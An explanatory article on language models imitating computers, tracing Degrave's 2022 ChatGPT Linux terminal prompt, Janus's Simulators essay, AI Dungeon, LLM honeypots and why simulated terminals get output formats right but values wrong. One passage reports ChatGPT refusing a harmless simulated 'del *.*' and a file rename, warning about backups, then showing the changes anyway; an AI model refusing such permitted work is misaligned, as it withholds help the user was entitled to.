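# Hallucinated computers: the Linux terminal inside ChatGPT, WorldSim, WebSim and the imagined internet

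## Text prediction, terminals and simulators: the background

An imagined computer exists only as text that a language model writes in reply to commands. Someone types `ls`, the Linux command that lists the contents of the current folder, and the model replies `Desktop  Documents  Downloads  notes.txt`. That folder isn't stored on any disk. The model has written the kind of list that usually follows `ls`. If the person then types `cat notes.txt`, which prints the file, the model will make up its contents too.

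The effect, which comes from ordinary text prediction, became widely known in early December 2022, when Jonas Degrave, a researcher at DeepMind, asked the newly released ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) linked to Degrave's post on 5 December and called the results "surprisingly realistic". WorldSim and WebSim, two products from 2024, used the same effect to create an imaginary command line and web browser.

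### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer one or a punctuation mark. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, shows how plain text becomes training material. The sentence "The answer is a question" supplies four exercises, in which the model must predict "answer" from "The", then "is" from "The answer", and so on. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a confident wrong prediction is penalized heavily. When several tokens could plausibly come next, the model minimizes its expected penalty by spreading the probability among them.

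To get new text out of the model, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. Let T be the transcript, meaning all the text of the session so far, which the model rereads before each reply. The probability of a reply with the tokens x₁ to xₙ is then

P(x₁ | T) × P(x₂ | T, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | T, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

In the file listing example, suppose that after `ls` the model gives `Desktop` a 40% probability, `bin` 15%, and thousands of other tokens the rest. If the model samples `Desktop`, the other usual folders in a user's home directory become likely, and `etc` and `usr`, which belong at the top level of a Linux disk, become unlikely. If it samples `bin`, the reverse happens. The folder's contents need not be fixed before the listing begins. The finished listing becomes part of the transcript and affects every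 later reply.

Each model has a context window, the largest amount of text it can process at once. When a session outgrows the window, the software has to drop or shorten part of the transcript, usually the oldest part. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now pretending to be a Linux machine* described ChatGPT as drawing on the entire conversation history, which is correct when the conversation fits in the window. In a longer session, the transcript given to the model may no longer contain any record of a file the user created near the beginning.

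A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Janus points out that a base model given a question may answer it, but may equally elaborate on it or continue the story it seems to come from. People who used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, learned to write the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with what they wanted. The essayist Gwern recorded that one such user, Sharif Shameem, got working interface code from a one-line description of some coloured buttons, and that the code often needed only small repairs or none. This method suits terminal sessions well. Given the first few lines of a session, a base model will write both the computer's output and the user's next command, because recorded sessions contain both. The surrounding software has to stop the text before that command.

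An assistant is a base model trained further, with examples and human ratings, to give helpful replies in one consistent voice. ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, is an assistant. It still produces one token at a time, but the user can make a request instead of writing the start of a document for it to continue. The further training also makes it harder to use the model as a simulator. Karan Malhotra of Nous Research, who made WorldSim, complained in a talk included in Latent Space's *WebSim, WorldSim, and The Summer of Simulative AI* (2024) that OpenAI's chat models kept returning to the assistant persona, and that users had to fight through it to reach anything else. Whether an imagined terminal is itself a role played by the assistant is disputed.

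### What stands behind a real terminal

A terminal was once a keyboard and a screen or printer, wired to a computer elsewhere. Today it is usually a window that does the same job, sending what the user types and showing the text that comes back. The shell is the program that reads each typed line, interprets it and starts the right program. The file system arranges the contents of the disk as named files in folders, which all branch from one root folder, written `/` in Linux.

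A virtual machine is a program that reproduces a whole computer, including its processor and disk, closely enough for an operating system to run on it without changes. It has no hardware of its own, but it carries out every instruction of the programs inside it, and a file saved there takes up space on a physical disk. The terminal Degrave described in his post *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT* was not a virtual machine in the usual sense.

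A computer's state is what is true of it at a given moment, such as which files exist, what they contain and which folder the user is in. On a real computer, a command c acts on the current state s and produces an output o and a new state s′, written (s′, o) = f(s, c). The user sees only the output, so a command can make a silent change. For example, `rm notes.txt` deletes a file and prints nothing, whereas `date` prints a line and changes practically nothing.

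An imagined computer, in its plain form, has no stored state s. The model draws each output from P(oₙ | c₁, o₁, …, cₙ), using only the list of past commands and outputs. After the silent deletion, the only evidence that `notes.txt` is gone is the command itself, followed by no output, and an earlier listing a few lines up still shows the file's name. To predict the next `ls` correctly, the model has to account for what the deletion did as well as what the screen showed.

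A simulated machine does have an advantage over a real one, which must have all its files from the start, whether or not anyone opens them. Janus describes language-model simulations as "partially observed and lazily-rendered", meaning that they need only a small amount of explicit state because the model can fill in details when they are needed. The model doesn't have to produce the contents of `notes.txt` until someone types `cat`. It can then generate any plausible note, but it has to show the same note if the file is opened again.

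### Simulator and simulacrum

*Simulators* appeared in September 2022, about three months before ChatGPT. Janus wrote it while at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and challenged the way that people who worried about advanced AI had long sorted possible systems by purpose. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the scheme with climate change: an agent would work to stop global warming unsupervised, a genie would write an angry letter to the coal industry when told to and then wait, and an oracle would answer questions about what to do.

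Janus argued that GPT, the family of text predictors that includes GPT-3, fits none of these descriptions. It is unlike an agent because it will continue the speech of a character with any goal, then switch to a character with the opposite goal if the scene changes. It is unlike an oracle because training rewards the likely continuation whether or not it is true, and a model that could only produce truths would be bad at fiction. It is unlike a genie because obedience is only one of many patterns of text it can continue.

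Janus proposed calling the model a "simulator". Repeatedly sampling tokens from a model and feeding them back extends the text according to a rule the model has learned from its data. The simulator is the model viewed as that rule, and a simulacrum is a particular thing that the rule carries forward. Janus compares the simulator to the rule of Conway's Game of Life, which switches cells in a grid on and off. A simulacrum is like a glider, a small pattern that moves across the grid and can be destroyed while the rule stays the same.

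The distinction matters when the output is wrong. Janus remarks that when a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course material, although those laws governed the movement of the student's pen. By the same reasoning, a bad answer to one prompt is weak evidence about what the model could produce from another. But Janus also warns that the comparison is imperfect, because the rule and the configuration have different roles in a language model than in physics. What a model has learned about Linux is largely stored in the model itself, so if an imagined terminal gets a command wrong under every prompt one tries, that is evidence about the simulator.

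The essay's simulacra include things that are not agents, although readers usually think of them as characters, and the essay encourages this by mostly discussing agents. Its opening summary allows for "agentic and non-agentic simulacra" and gives rocks as an example of something that a physical rule can carry forward without any goals. Janus later observes that a better predictor can still predict things that are not agents, "like the weather", mentions environments that develop alongside the characters in them, and lists exploring virtual environments among the uses of such a model. Janus also remarks, about training, that many predictions, such as the year in a timestamp, reflect how the world is arranged and have nothing to do with anyone's aims. A Linux machine fits among these cases, and a session at its terminal contains two simulacra if the model is also writing the user's commands.

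These remarks are brief, however, and a computer is harder to imitate than the weather in a story, because any plausible storm will do but a file's size in bytes is either right or wrong. Janus says that GPT's training produces realism rather than correctness. Terminal output can easily be realistic but wrong, since "Permission denied" is a realistic reply to almost any command, whether or not a real computer would give it.

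One open question in Janus's essay is what happens when a training example omits information that helped determine how its text continued. Terminal sessions on the web are full of such omissions. A forum post, for example, shows what a command printed but seldom what was on the disk. A model trained on such posts has had to predict outputs from an incomplete view of the machine, which prepares it better for inventing a disk's contents than for keeping track of them.

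Janus makes the theory conditional on the model being "inner-aligned", here meaning that training really did produce a predictor and not something with aims of its own. The theory also concerns what happens when one samples text from the model, and does not imply that the network contains a small working computer.

### Precedents before ChatGPT

By 2019, a language model could already write text to match a web address. *CTRL* (2019) introduced a model from the software company Salesforce with 1.63 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It wrote text to suit a "control code", a label at the start that could specify a domain, style, topic or date. The codes came from structure that already accompanied the training text, and Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* explains that a URL could serve as one, with no further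 prompt. CTRL had no session in which a second page would have to agree with the first.

Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University in Utah, released the text adventure AI Dungeon in April 2019. It opened with a mock shell prompt, `Adventurer@AIDungeon:~$ ./EnterDungeon`. Walton wrote this opening by hand. According to Boing Boing's *AI Dungeon offers infinite, baffling adventures created with GPT-2* (2019), a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 117 million parameters generated nearly everything after it, using the initial prompt, the last block of story and the player's last action, but nothing in between. The release notice for AI Dungeon 2, dated 5 December 2019, announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a game that accepted any action the player could put into words, instead of the first version's numbered options.

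Game Developer likened the result to a 1980s Infocom text adventure with no limits on what the player could enter, but noted that it occasionally lost track of a situation over several turns. It did so for the same reason that an imagined terminal has trouble with `rm`. A conventional adventure game records where each object is. 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, a history of AI Dungeon, stresses that the GPT version kept no record of characters, places or possessions, and that adding an inventory, which is trivial in an ordinary text game, was almost impossible. Walton's company could only give the model more text. It let players pin facts to be included in every request, and it lengthened the history to the last eight exchanges.

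Feeding the transcript back could also cause problems. Under the release notice for AI Dungeon 2, players posted sessions that had got stuck. In one, the line "You feel strong" began to repeat after the player took a cure for a zombie plague. It kept filling the replies when the player tried to go home to mom and to resurrect someone called Kevin. The most likely explanation is that each repetition in the transcript made the next one more probable. The same dependence on earlier text lets an invented file keep its contents. Another player began a game as AI Dungeon 2 itself, created a programmer named Nick Walton inside the story and gave him GPT-2.

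The closest documented forerunner of the ChatGPT terminal comes from users of Emacs, a programmable text editor. Shane Mulligan (2021) presented tools for GPT-3 and for Codex, OpenAI's model for computer code, in *Imaginary Programming*, a talk for EmacsConf that November. One of them, "ii", offered what he called "fully imaginary terminals", into which the user could import libraries that did not exist. The slides also list an "Imaginary Web" as a subject. Mulligan predicted that generating fictional websites would become very easy, and that people would then need a source of truth.

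Mulligan explained in most detail a way to define a function without writing its body. The programmer supplies a name such as `generate-fib-sequence`, perhaps with a comment and some arguments, and the model predicts what the function would have returned, without running any code for the sequence. A listener asked how a function could be useful if it gave a different result each time. Mulligan replied that the software saved the first result for any given arguments, and that one could also set the model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is, to zero.

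The talk is weak evidence of how well any of this worked. Mulligan was short of time and skipped the terminals to get to the functions. When listeners asked for a live example afterwards, a translation function failed, apparently because of a recent change to the library. The talk does establish that the imaginary terminal existed as an idea and as a named tool a year before ChatGPT. Few people could try it, and Mulligan guessed that perhaps no other Emacs user had had access to GPT-3 for so long. ChatGPT needed only a browser and an account, and its users could ask for a terminal in plain English.

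## The 2022 Linux terminal and how it kept its files

Frederic Besse was one of the people who asked ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal, and he told Jonas Degrave about the result. Degrave wrote about it the same day on his site, engraved.blog, and readers were sharing the link elsewhere by the early hours of 4 December 2022, four days after ChatGPT's release. Degrave credited Besse with the idea in the post, although much of the later coverage named only Degrave.

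### The prompt, clause by clause

Degrave's seven-sentence prompt begins "I want you to act as a Linux terminal". In the second sentence, Degrave explains that the user will type commands and ChatGPT will reply with what the terminal "should show", meaning the contents of its screen. The prompt doesn't mention a disk, a user name, a version of Linux or any files, so ChatGPT had to invent all of them.

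The next two sentences restrain ChatGPT's usual habits as an assistant. It must put the output "inside one unique code block, and nothing else". A code block is a box that chat programs use to show computer text in fixed-width letters with its line breaks preserved. "Do not write explanations" rules out the friendly explanation of `pwd` that ChatGPT would otherwise tend to add.

The fifth sentence, "Do not type commands unless I instruct you to do so," is meant to counter the tendency of language models to write the user's next command as well as the computer's output. LangChain's *ChatGPT Clone*, part of the documentation for a software library that connects programs to language models, records a rerun of Degrave's commands through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs send text to the company's models. The text sent to the model still included the fifth sentence, but when the user typed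 `cd ~`, which moves to the home folder and prints nothing, the model repeated the command, added a `pwd` that nobody had typed, and answered it with `/home/user`.

The sixth sentence of Degrave's prompt told ChatGPT that anything in curly brackets was a remark to ChatGPT itself, since a real terminal would try to run an English sentence as a command. This lets the user ask for things that no Linux terminal could provide, such as a file of jokes that nobody has written. ChatGPT could also use the brackets in its replies. *Chatbots in a Honeypot World* (McKee and Noever, 2023) used almost the same prompt to get a Mac terminal, and ChatGPT answered `whoami`, the command that prints the user's name, with `{Your user name}`. It described the output instead of inventing a name.

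The prompt ends with the first command, `pwd`, which prints the path of the current folder, so the path ChatGPT gives in reply is the first fact about the simulated machine.

Degrave's prompt left nearly everything about the machine open, and different runs of his commands produced different machines. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents models trained to imitate computers, and its example prompt supplies most of the details missing from his. It tells the model that it is a "Terminal World Model" and specifies Ubuntu 22.04.3, Python 3.10.12, a 64 GB disk with 41 GB free and a working folder called `/workspace`. It also includes eight sample turns and rules for keeping track of side effects. The team says it describes the starting state because, together with the history and the latest command, this narrows down what the next output should be.

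### The machine Degrave found

Degrave's first command, `pwd`, returned the root folder, `/`. McKee and Noever started with the same command and got `/home/user`. The LangChain page prints `/home/user` as the first reply, but its next request to the model records that reply as `/`, presumably because someone ran the first step twice. A real terminal usually opens in the user's home folder, so `/home/user` is the more realistic answer, but the prompt doesn't specify a starting folder.

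Degrave called his home folder "bare-bones". In the other two sessions, the model listed the same eight folders, from `Desktop` to `Videos`. Many Linux desktop systems create these folders for a new user, so the model could produce the list without information about a particular machine.

Degrave then asked for a file of jokes. In the LangChain version, the request was `{Please make a file jokes.txt inside and put some jokes inside}`. When he had ChatGPT display the file, the jokes were there, and he concluded that ChatGPT understood Linux machines to be "stateful", meaning that changes made to them last. The rerun suggests a simpler explanation. There the model responded with a command to create the file, then three `echo` lines, each containing a complete joke. (`echo` repeats whatever text follows it, and `>` or `>>` sends that text to a file.) To display `jokes.txt` after that, the model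 would only have to copy three jokes that were already on the screen, so getting them right would be weak evidence that it can keep track of changes to a disk.

Degrave ran two small Python programs, one of which seemed to finish faster than on his laptop. He then tried Docker, which packages a program with the files it needs and runs it in isolation. His long command line was meant to write a short script, write the recipe for a package containing it, build the package and run it to display "Hello from Docker". In LangChain's copy of the command, the script has an opening quotation mark but no closing one, so a real shell would have stopped with a syntax error. The model printed "Hello from Docker" anyway, as the command was evidently intended to do, but showed none of the progress output that a real build prints.

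Before turning to the internet, Degrave checked the hardware with `nvidia-smi`, a command that reports on any Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) in the machine. "Nope, no GPU," Degrave wrote. In the rerun, the model's output listed a GeForce card running at 45 °C with 10,206 MiB of memory, and was dated Saturday 15 May 2021, which is the correct weekday for that date. Neither answer was wrong, since no earlier text had determined whether the machine had a GPU, but later output in each session had to match the answer already given to stay consistent.

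### The transcript as the disk

ChatGPT could store `jokes.txt` only in the conversation. Stratechery's *AI Homework*, a commentary from the first days after ChatGPT's release, explained that the chatbot's memory came from resending the earlier chat with each new message. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* still calls each request to a model "independent and stateless". OpenAI's servers can now store a conversation for a developer, but the company still charges for all the earlier text as input at every turn.

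The LangChain page prints everything the software sent to the model. Each request contains a general description of an AI assistant, then the recent history, then the new command. The developers had set the software to keep only the last two exchanges, so Degrave's prompt appears as history in the second and third requests and is gone by the fourth. The model kept acting as a terminal without any instruction to do so, because the two exchanges still in the request looked like a terminal session. The jokes stayed in the history for two more requests, then dropped out. If someone had asked for `jokes.txt` after that, the model could only have made up new jokes or reported that the file didn't exist.

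Let c now stand for the instructions, h for the history of commands and outputs, and a for the latest command. The output o is then a draw from a probability distribution:

o ~ p(o | c, h, a)

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for a language model prompted to imitate an environment, and the Qwen Team's version is almost the same. After each turn, the command and output are added to the history, so that h′ = (h, a, o). Wrong outputs are added in the same way as right ones, with no mark to help the model tell them apart when it makes its next prediction.

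With no stored state to consult, the model has to work out the contents of the files from the text before each reply. Suppose a user types these four commands:

`echo red > f`
`cp f g`
`echo blue > f`
`cat g`

The first three commands print nothing. They put "red" in `f`, copy `f` to `g`, and then replace the contents of `f` with "blue". A real computer answers the fourth command by looking up the stored contents of `g`. The model has to work out from the history that `g` was copied from `f` when `f` still contained "red", and disregard the more recent "blue". The history contains all the necessary information, but the model can make a mistake in tracing it.

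Long and colleagues point out that rereading past outputs may not reveal a silent change, so a simulator has to infer the change when it happens and preserve it. The 2022 terminal could preserve only what was in the text, so ChatGPT had to account for a single silent command in every later reply, however much text followed it.

### Early reactions

Some readers thought the machine was real. One commenter on *Friday Squid Blogging* (2022), an open thread on the security expert's site Schneier on Security, wrote on 4 December that every session looked like a virtual machine. The commenter believed ChatGPT knew it had real storage and network access, and found this "very scary". A blog post from the same day, *Computers inside computers inside computers…* (2022), was more accurate. It described storing a file in a file system "that did not exist until you asked" and that, under most definitions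 of "exist", didn't exist anywhere.

Other readers doubted the post itself. One, who couldn't try the prompt because ChatGPT was overloaded, asked on a discussion forum whether anyone could confirm that it worked. This reader could believe that a language model might fake a login sequence, but the whole session seemed to them close to impossible without a real Linux machine behind it or a very selective choice of replies. Someone replied by comparing ChatGPT to a friend who agrees to play the part of a computer but takes no notes about which files you have created. The comparison fits the formula above, except that ChatGPT can reread the whole conversation.

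Most press coverage recognised that ChatGPT was imitating a terminal, though the wording was inconsistent. Hackaday's *A VM In An AI*, published on 10 December, began with Degrave gaining access to a "complete Linux virtual machine" inside the model's imagination, and ended by calling it an illusion. For Hackaday, a software version number from the imagined internet had revealed the illusion, while the files had raised no suspicion. TechRadar incorrectly wrote that ChatGPT had gone "as far as executing Python code". Stratechery correctly explained that ChatGPT was producing its best guess at the program's output. TechRadar also reported that another user had got ChatGPT to imitate a bulletin board system, the kind of computer people dialled into before the web, including the modem call and a chatroom containing someone called Lisa.

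None of this coverage tested whether the files behaved properly over a long session. Someone replying to the doubter had already done so.

### Neal's session of 4 December

Radford Neal answered the question with a transcript of more than 80 commands. He wrote his own prompt, shorter than Degrave's, asking ChatGPT to pretend to be a terminal window running bash, the usual Linux shell, and to leave out commentary. Neal reported that the effect was real but far from perfect.

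ChatGPT made several mistakes at the start of the session. It said the current folder was `/home/user`, but when asked for that folder's contents, it listed the folders found at the top of the disk. When Neal tried to enter `home`, ChatGPT replied with a list that included `home`, followed by an error saying that `home` did not exist. It also denied him permission to save a file in `/tmp`, a folder that Linux normally lets every user write to.

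The simulated terminal worked better after Neal typed `sudo bash`, which starts a shell with an administrator's powers. From then on, nearly every reply included a prompt line such as `root@hostname:/tmp#`, which names the user and the current folder. This probably helped because the model no longer had to work out either one from old commands. Neal could save "hi there" in `/tmp/x` and get it back. After he moved to `/tmp`, the shorter command `cat x` found the same file.

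His best test used a one-line program in the language C that prints "ho ho". He saved it as `z.c`, compiled it with `gcc` and ran it, and ChatGPT printed "ho ho". Next he put the program's text through `tr h g`, which changes every h to g, and saved the result under the same name:

`echo 'main(){printf("ho ho\n");}' | tr h g >z.c`

He compiled and ran it again, and ChatGPT printed "go go". Neither the `tr` command nor the compiler had printed anything, so the altered program had never appeared in the transcript, and ChatGPT couldn't have copied "go go" from an earlier line. It had to derive the output from the original program's text and the effect of `tr`.

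Neal then tried a harder test. He created two folders, `flub` and `glik`, and compiled a version of the program into each. The version in `flub` had g in place of h, and the one in `glik` had a capital H. Both came from a file called `z.c`, which he overwrote in between. ChatGPT gave the correct output for each, printing "go go" for `flub/z` and "Ho Ho" for `glik/z`. Later he used the `mv` command to move everything in `flub` to another folder, `xbb`. When he tried to run `flub/z`, ChatGPT replied that there was no such file, and when he ran `xbb/z`, it printed "go go". The error alone is weak evidence that ChatGPT had kept track of the move, since it had been reporting missing files from the start of the session, sometimes wrongly. But the program also ran from its new location, which makes a lucky guess unlikely.

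But some much easier requests failed. Three commands after asking for three copies of `/tmp/x`, Neal asked for `/tmp/x` followed by `/tmp/y`, and ChatGPT printed the pair three times, perhaps repeating the pattern of its earlier reply, which was still in the transcript. In another test, Neal copied the first 15 characters of `z.c` to a new file, `w.c`, and added a new ending. Those characters stop just before the words that `z.c` prints, so the new program should have printed only "veeeeely", but ChatGPT's version printed "go veeeeely". The "go" was also out of date, because `z.c` by then contained "Ho Ho". When Neal displayed `w.c`, the file contained the "go" too.

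ChatGPT also made mistakes when listing files. Neal made three more folders in `/tmp` and typed `ls`. ChatGPT listed eight items, including the new folders, but left out `x` and `y`, although it had shown him their contents earlier and nobody had deleted them. He then created four more files, `a`, `b`, `c` and `d`, but a later, more detailed listing showed only the same eight names. When he created a file called `xx` and immediately asked for another listing, ChatGPT included it. ChatGPT seems to have worked from its last listing and added only the newest change, so a file it left out once would probably stay out.

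The four files produced the strangest errors. Neal put the letter A in `a`, X in `b`, T in `c` and H in `d`, and the terminal printed no output. He then displayed the files in various combinations, sometimes with `sort`, which puts lines in alphabetical order. The table gives his commands in the order he typed them, with commas in place of line breaks.

| Command | Correct output | ChatGPT's output |
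|---|---|---|
| `cat a b c d \| sort` | A, H, T, X | A, H, T, X |
| `cat a a c b d d` | A, A, T, X, H, H | AA, CT, B, HD, HD |
| `cat a a c b d d \| sort` | A, A, H, H, T, X | AA, B, CT, HD, HD |
| `cat a b c d \| sort` | A, H, T, X | A, H, T, X |
| `cat a b b c c d \| sort` | A, H, T, T, X, X | A, B, B, C, C, D |

The first answer is a real success because no earlier output contained it. In the second, ChatGPT mixed the files' names with their contents, so `c`, which held T, came out as "CT". The third answer is the second sorted alphabetically, so it matches the earlier mistake rather than the files. The fourth command repeats the first, so ChatGPT could have copied its earlier answer. In the fifth, it printed the file names in capitals and ignored the contents.

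The transcript contained the right letters throughout, in the commands that created the files. ChatGPT used them correctly once, but failed to match them to the file names when the names came in a new order with repeats. The forum reader who had asked the question thought the agreement between the second and third answers was especially typical of a language model, and found the whole transcript, with its mix of impressive and wrong outputs, much closer to what one would expect.

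Neal was not very surprised that the files worked as well as they did. ChatGPT could already track the values of variables in program code, though somewhat unreliably, and tracking the contents of a file is a similar task. The comparison is a good one because a program that sets x to 5 and then adds 1 doesn't print anything either. The web also has far more examples of code than of complete terminal sessions.

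### Deletions and refusals

McKee and Noever thought ChatGPT could serve as a honeypot, a decoy computer that security teams set up so that attackers will break in and reveal their methods. They tried this in ten short sessions on imagined Linux, Windows and Mac systems.

In the Linux session, the user saved a one-line Python program with `echo` and `>`. This should print nothing, but ChatGPT printed `/home/user/Documents`. It did the same when the user added a second line to the program and when they deleted the folder `Videos`. A likely explanation is that, in recorded sessions, a command that prints nothing is followed by a new prompt, which often contains a path. Training an assistant to reply may also make an empty reply improbable.

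The path was also wrong because nobody had moved to `Documents`. When McKee and Noever typed `ls`, ChatGPT listed the home folder, with `Documents` still in it, `Videos` gone and the Python program `test.py` added. It had printed something after each command that should have printed nothing, but it still got the changes right. It was less exact about the program. The text in the second `echo` command began with `\n`, which the researchers evidently meant as a line break. In bash, plain `echo` writes those two characters literally, so Python would have rejected the whole file. ChatGPT ran it as intended and printed both greetings.

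In one of the Windows sessions, McKee and Noever typed `del *.*`, which deletes every file in the current folder. ChatGPT apologized, said that it couldn't execute the command, and warned them to make a backup. When they then asked for the folder's contents, ChatGPT showed an empty folder, as if the simulated terminal had run the command.

They then asked ChatGPT to change the extension of every `.bat` file to `.mp4`. It refused in the same way, and again the next listing showed the change, with a file called `file.mp4`. McKee and Noever noted that ChatGPT had carried out the instruction "under protest", but they didn't mention a more serious problem. `del *.*` had already removed the only `.bat` file in that folder, `file.bat`, and the listing after the deletion was empty, so there was nothing left to rename. ChatGPT brought back the deleted file, with its old size of 27 bytes and its old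 date, because the latest command implied that such a file existed. It did this even though the empty listing was a visible trace of the deletion, which most deletions don't leave.

McKee and Noever estimated ChatGPT's memory at up to 8,000 tokens and suggested that an attacker might explore the decoy for hours before ChatGPT needed new instructions. Their sessions give little support for this. The Linux session lasted eight commands before they switched it to Windows, and `Videos` promptly reappeared. They also did not count errors or compare the output with a real machine's.

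Others later built such decoys. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, dates the first shell honeypot with a built-in language model to 2024. The problems resembled those of the December 2022 terminal. *SBASH* (2025) lists a lack of state management among the known challenges, and describes an earlier system that answered wrongly because the model had no information about whether `.bashrc`, a common settings file, was present. An attacker can check in two commands whether a new file persists, and *LLMHoney* (2025) warns that a model may "forget" that the attacker created the file and report it missing.

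## Printing a program's output without running the program

A Python program that printed the first ten prime numbers took about 30 seconds on Degrave's laptop and seemed to finish in about 10 in ChatGPT. Degrave remarked that for some applications the virtual machine was already faster than his laptop.

The comparison alone doesn't show that ChatGPT never ran the program, since OpenAI's servers could easily be three times as fast as a laptop. But a language model does nearly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so ChatGPT's ten seconds depended on how much it had to write. The first ten primes, from 2 to 29, fit on one short line. The program Degrave used was designed to be short rather than efficient, so his laptop had to do a lot of unnecessary computation before it could print that line. ChatGPT only had to write the line, which appears so often on the web that the model may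 have memorized it.

Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, a report on a language model called Code World Model, gives a standard estimate of the arithmetic. The number of operations per token during training is about

M = 6N + 6dLS

Here N is the number of parameters, L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token inside a layer, and S is the length of the text. Writing a token takes roughly a third as much computation as training on one, because training also involves adjusting the parameters. For Code World Model, with 32 billion parameters, 64 layers and a d of 6,144, the second term is about a tenth of the first when the text is 8,192 tokens long, so a long session slows the replies a little. The formula has no term for the difficulty of the program whose output the model is writing, so a laborious program doesn't slow them.

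Degrave's test would have made this obvious if the program had repeated its whole search a hundred times before printing the same line. The laptop would then have needed about 50 minutes, and ChatGPT still about ten seconds. ChatGPT can even respond to a program that never finishes. Neal typed `yes`, which prints the letter y until someone stops it, and immediately got "missing operand", an error that many Linux commands give but `yes` doesn't.

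### Right format, wrong value

Neal's transcript from 4 December shows how well ChatGPT predicted output that has a single correct answer:

| Task | Correct output | ChatGPT's output |
|---|---|---|
| `seq 7 22 \| grep 1` | 10 to 19, then 21 | 11, 17, 21 |
| `seq 1 22 \| grep 1` | 1, 10 to 19, then 21 | 1, 11, 21 |
| 5+7 in base 5, using `bc` | 22 | 12, then 32 |
| Count the lines, words and bytes in `cde` | 1, 1, 4 | 1, 3, 5 |
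| `while` loop with x=6, y=1 | 6, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 3 |
| `while` loop with x=7, y=1 | 7, 5, 4, 3 | 6, 5, 4, 3 |

`seq 7 22` lists the whole numbers from 7 to 22, and `grep 1` keeps those that contain the digit 1. ChatGPT's lines all contain a 1, but most of the correct lines are missing. `bc` is a calculator. Twelve is two fives and two ones, so it is written as 22 in base 5, while 32 in base 5 is seventeen. In the counting task, ChatGPT may have confused letters with words. It should have counted four bytes, the last of which is the invisible character that ends the line.

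Neal's loop prints x on each pass unless y is 0, then subtracts 1 from both. It stops when x is no longer greater than 2:

| Pass | x | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | nothing |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | −2 | 3 |

ChatGPT's answer, 5, 4, 3, is what the loop would print if y started at 0. It made the same mistake when Neal started x at 7. Both times it printed the right number of lines but left the wrong value out of the countdown. Perhaps the model inferred from the code that the loop would skip a value, but not which one. Or it may have written a countdown that started one too low.

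These replies look like real terminal output. ChatGPT made some formatting errors, such as having `bc` repeat the sum before answering it, but wrong values were much more common and harder to spot. When Neal copied 15 characters one at a time with `dd`, ChatGPT produced the usual three-part report, but it listed 15 bytes copied and only 1 one-byte record. It also gave the speed as 0.2 kB/s, although the time it had just printed implies about 240 kB/s. When asked to count the contents of `/bin`, ChatGPT reported 179 lines and 1,378 words. Each program name is a single word, so the line and word counts should have matched, and ChatGPT had earlier listed 56 programs there.

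Neal also asked for a calendar of 1926. It was the longest reply in the session, yet ChatGPT put eight of the twelve months on the right weekdays, so length alone doesn't explain which answers went wrong. March, July, August and December each started on the wrong day. ChatGPT doesn't seem to have worked out each month's first day from the end of the month before, because its March ended on a Thursday and its April also began, correctly, on a Thursday. The year 1926 has the same calendar as 2010 and 2021, so the training data probably included all twelve months many times, and is much less likely to have included Neal's loop.

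In larger tests, too, models got the format right more often than the answer. *CRUXEval* (2024) tests models on 800 short Python functions. Code World Model, which Meta trained to write out a Python program's execution line by line, followed the required format in 99.6% of cases on this test but got the final output right in 88.0%. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested several newer models on longer programs. Of their 6,790 wrong answers, 5,835 still followed the requested format. This is unsurprising, since the format of a command's output is the same in thousands of examples, while its value depends on an input the model may never have seen.

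### A fixed amount of computation per token

ChatGPT and Code World Model are both transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, each of which uses a mechanism called attention to collect information from earlier tokens. Each layer can build on the results of the layers below it, so the model can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another before it produces the next token. To continue a calculation beyond that, it has to write down an intermediate result, which then enters the bottom layer as part of the text. A Python interpreter has no such limit and repeats a loop as many times as the program requires.

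A real shell doesn't print "x is now 5 and y is 0" between two lines of output, and Neal had asked for no commentary. That instruction made the terminal convincing, but it also kept the model from writing out intermediate results to work from.

The limit explains why long calculations fail, but it can't fully explain Neal's results. ChatGPT got the first line of his loop's output wrong, even though that line depends on a single test (x is 6 and y isn't 0, so the loop prints 6). It also skipped 10 in the output of `grep 1`, which is easy to work out one number at a time.

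Part of the trouble may be that models receive text as tokens. A number like 10 is often a single token, so the model's input doesn't directly show that it contains a 1. Commands that count or search for characters, like `wc` and `grep`, depend on this information. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) found a similar weakness in Code World Model. Text strings made up 46% of the correct outputs on *CRUXEval* but 73% of the model's wrong answers. In one case, the program had to split `a-.-.b` at each `-.`. Written alone, `-.` is one token, but the longer string is tokenized without it, and the model failed to find the separator.

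Rahmani then gave the model small functions nested inside one another. The model got all 70 cases right with five nested functions on numbers, lists and other non-string data. With string functions, it got 75% right when two were nested and only 25% when five were. Rahmani had kept only string functions that the model usually got right individually, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If the errors were independent, the model would get five in a row right about 79% of the time, so combining the functions made the task much harder. Rahmani's explanation is that each change to a string can completely rearrange its tokens.

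### Writing out the steps

A model can get past the limit on computation per token by writing more tokens. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2021 in which Nye and colleagues trained transformers to write out a function's intermediate values on a "scratchpad". This worked better than predicting the result directly.

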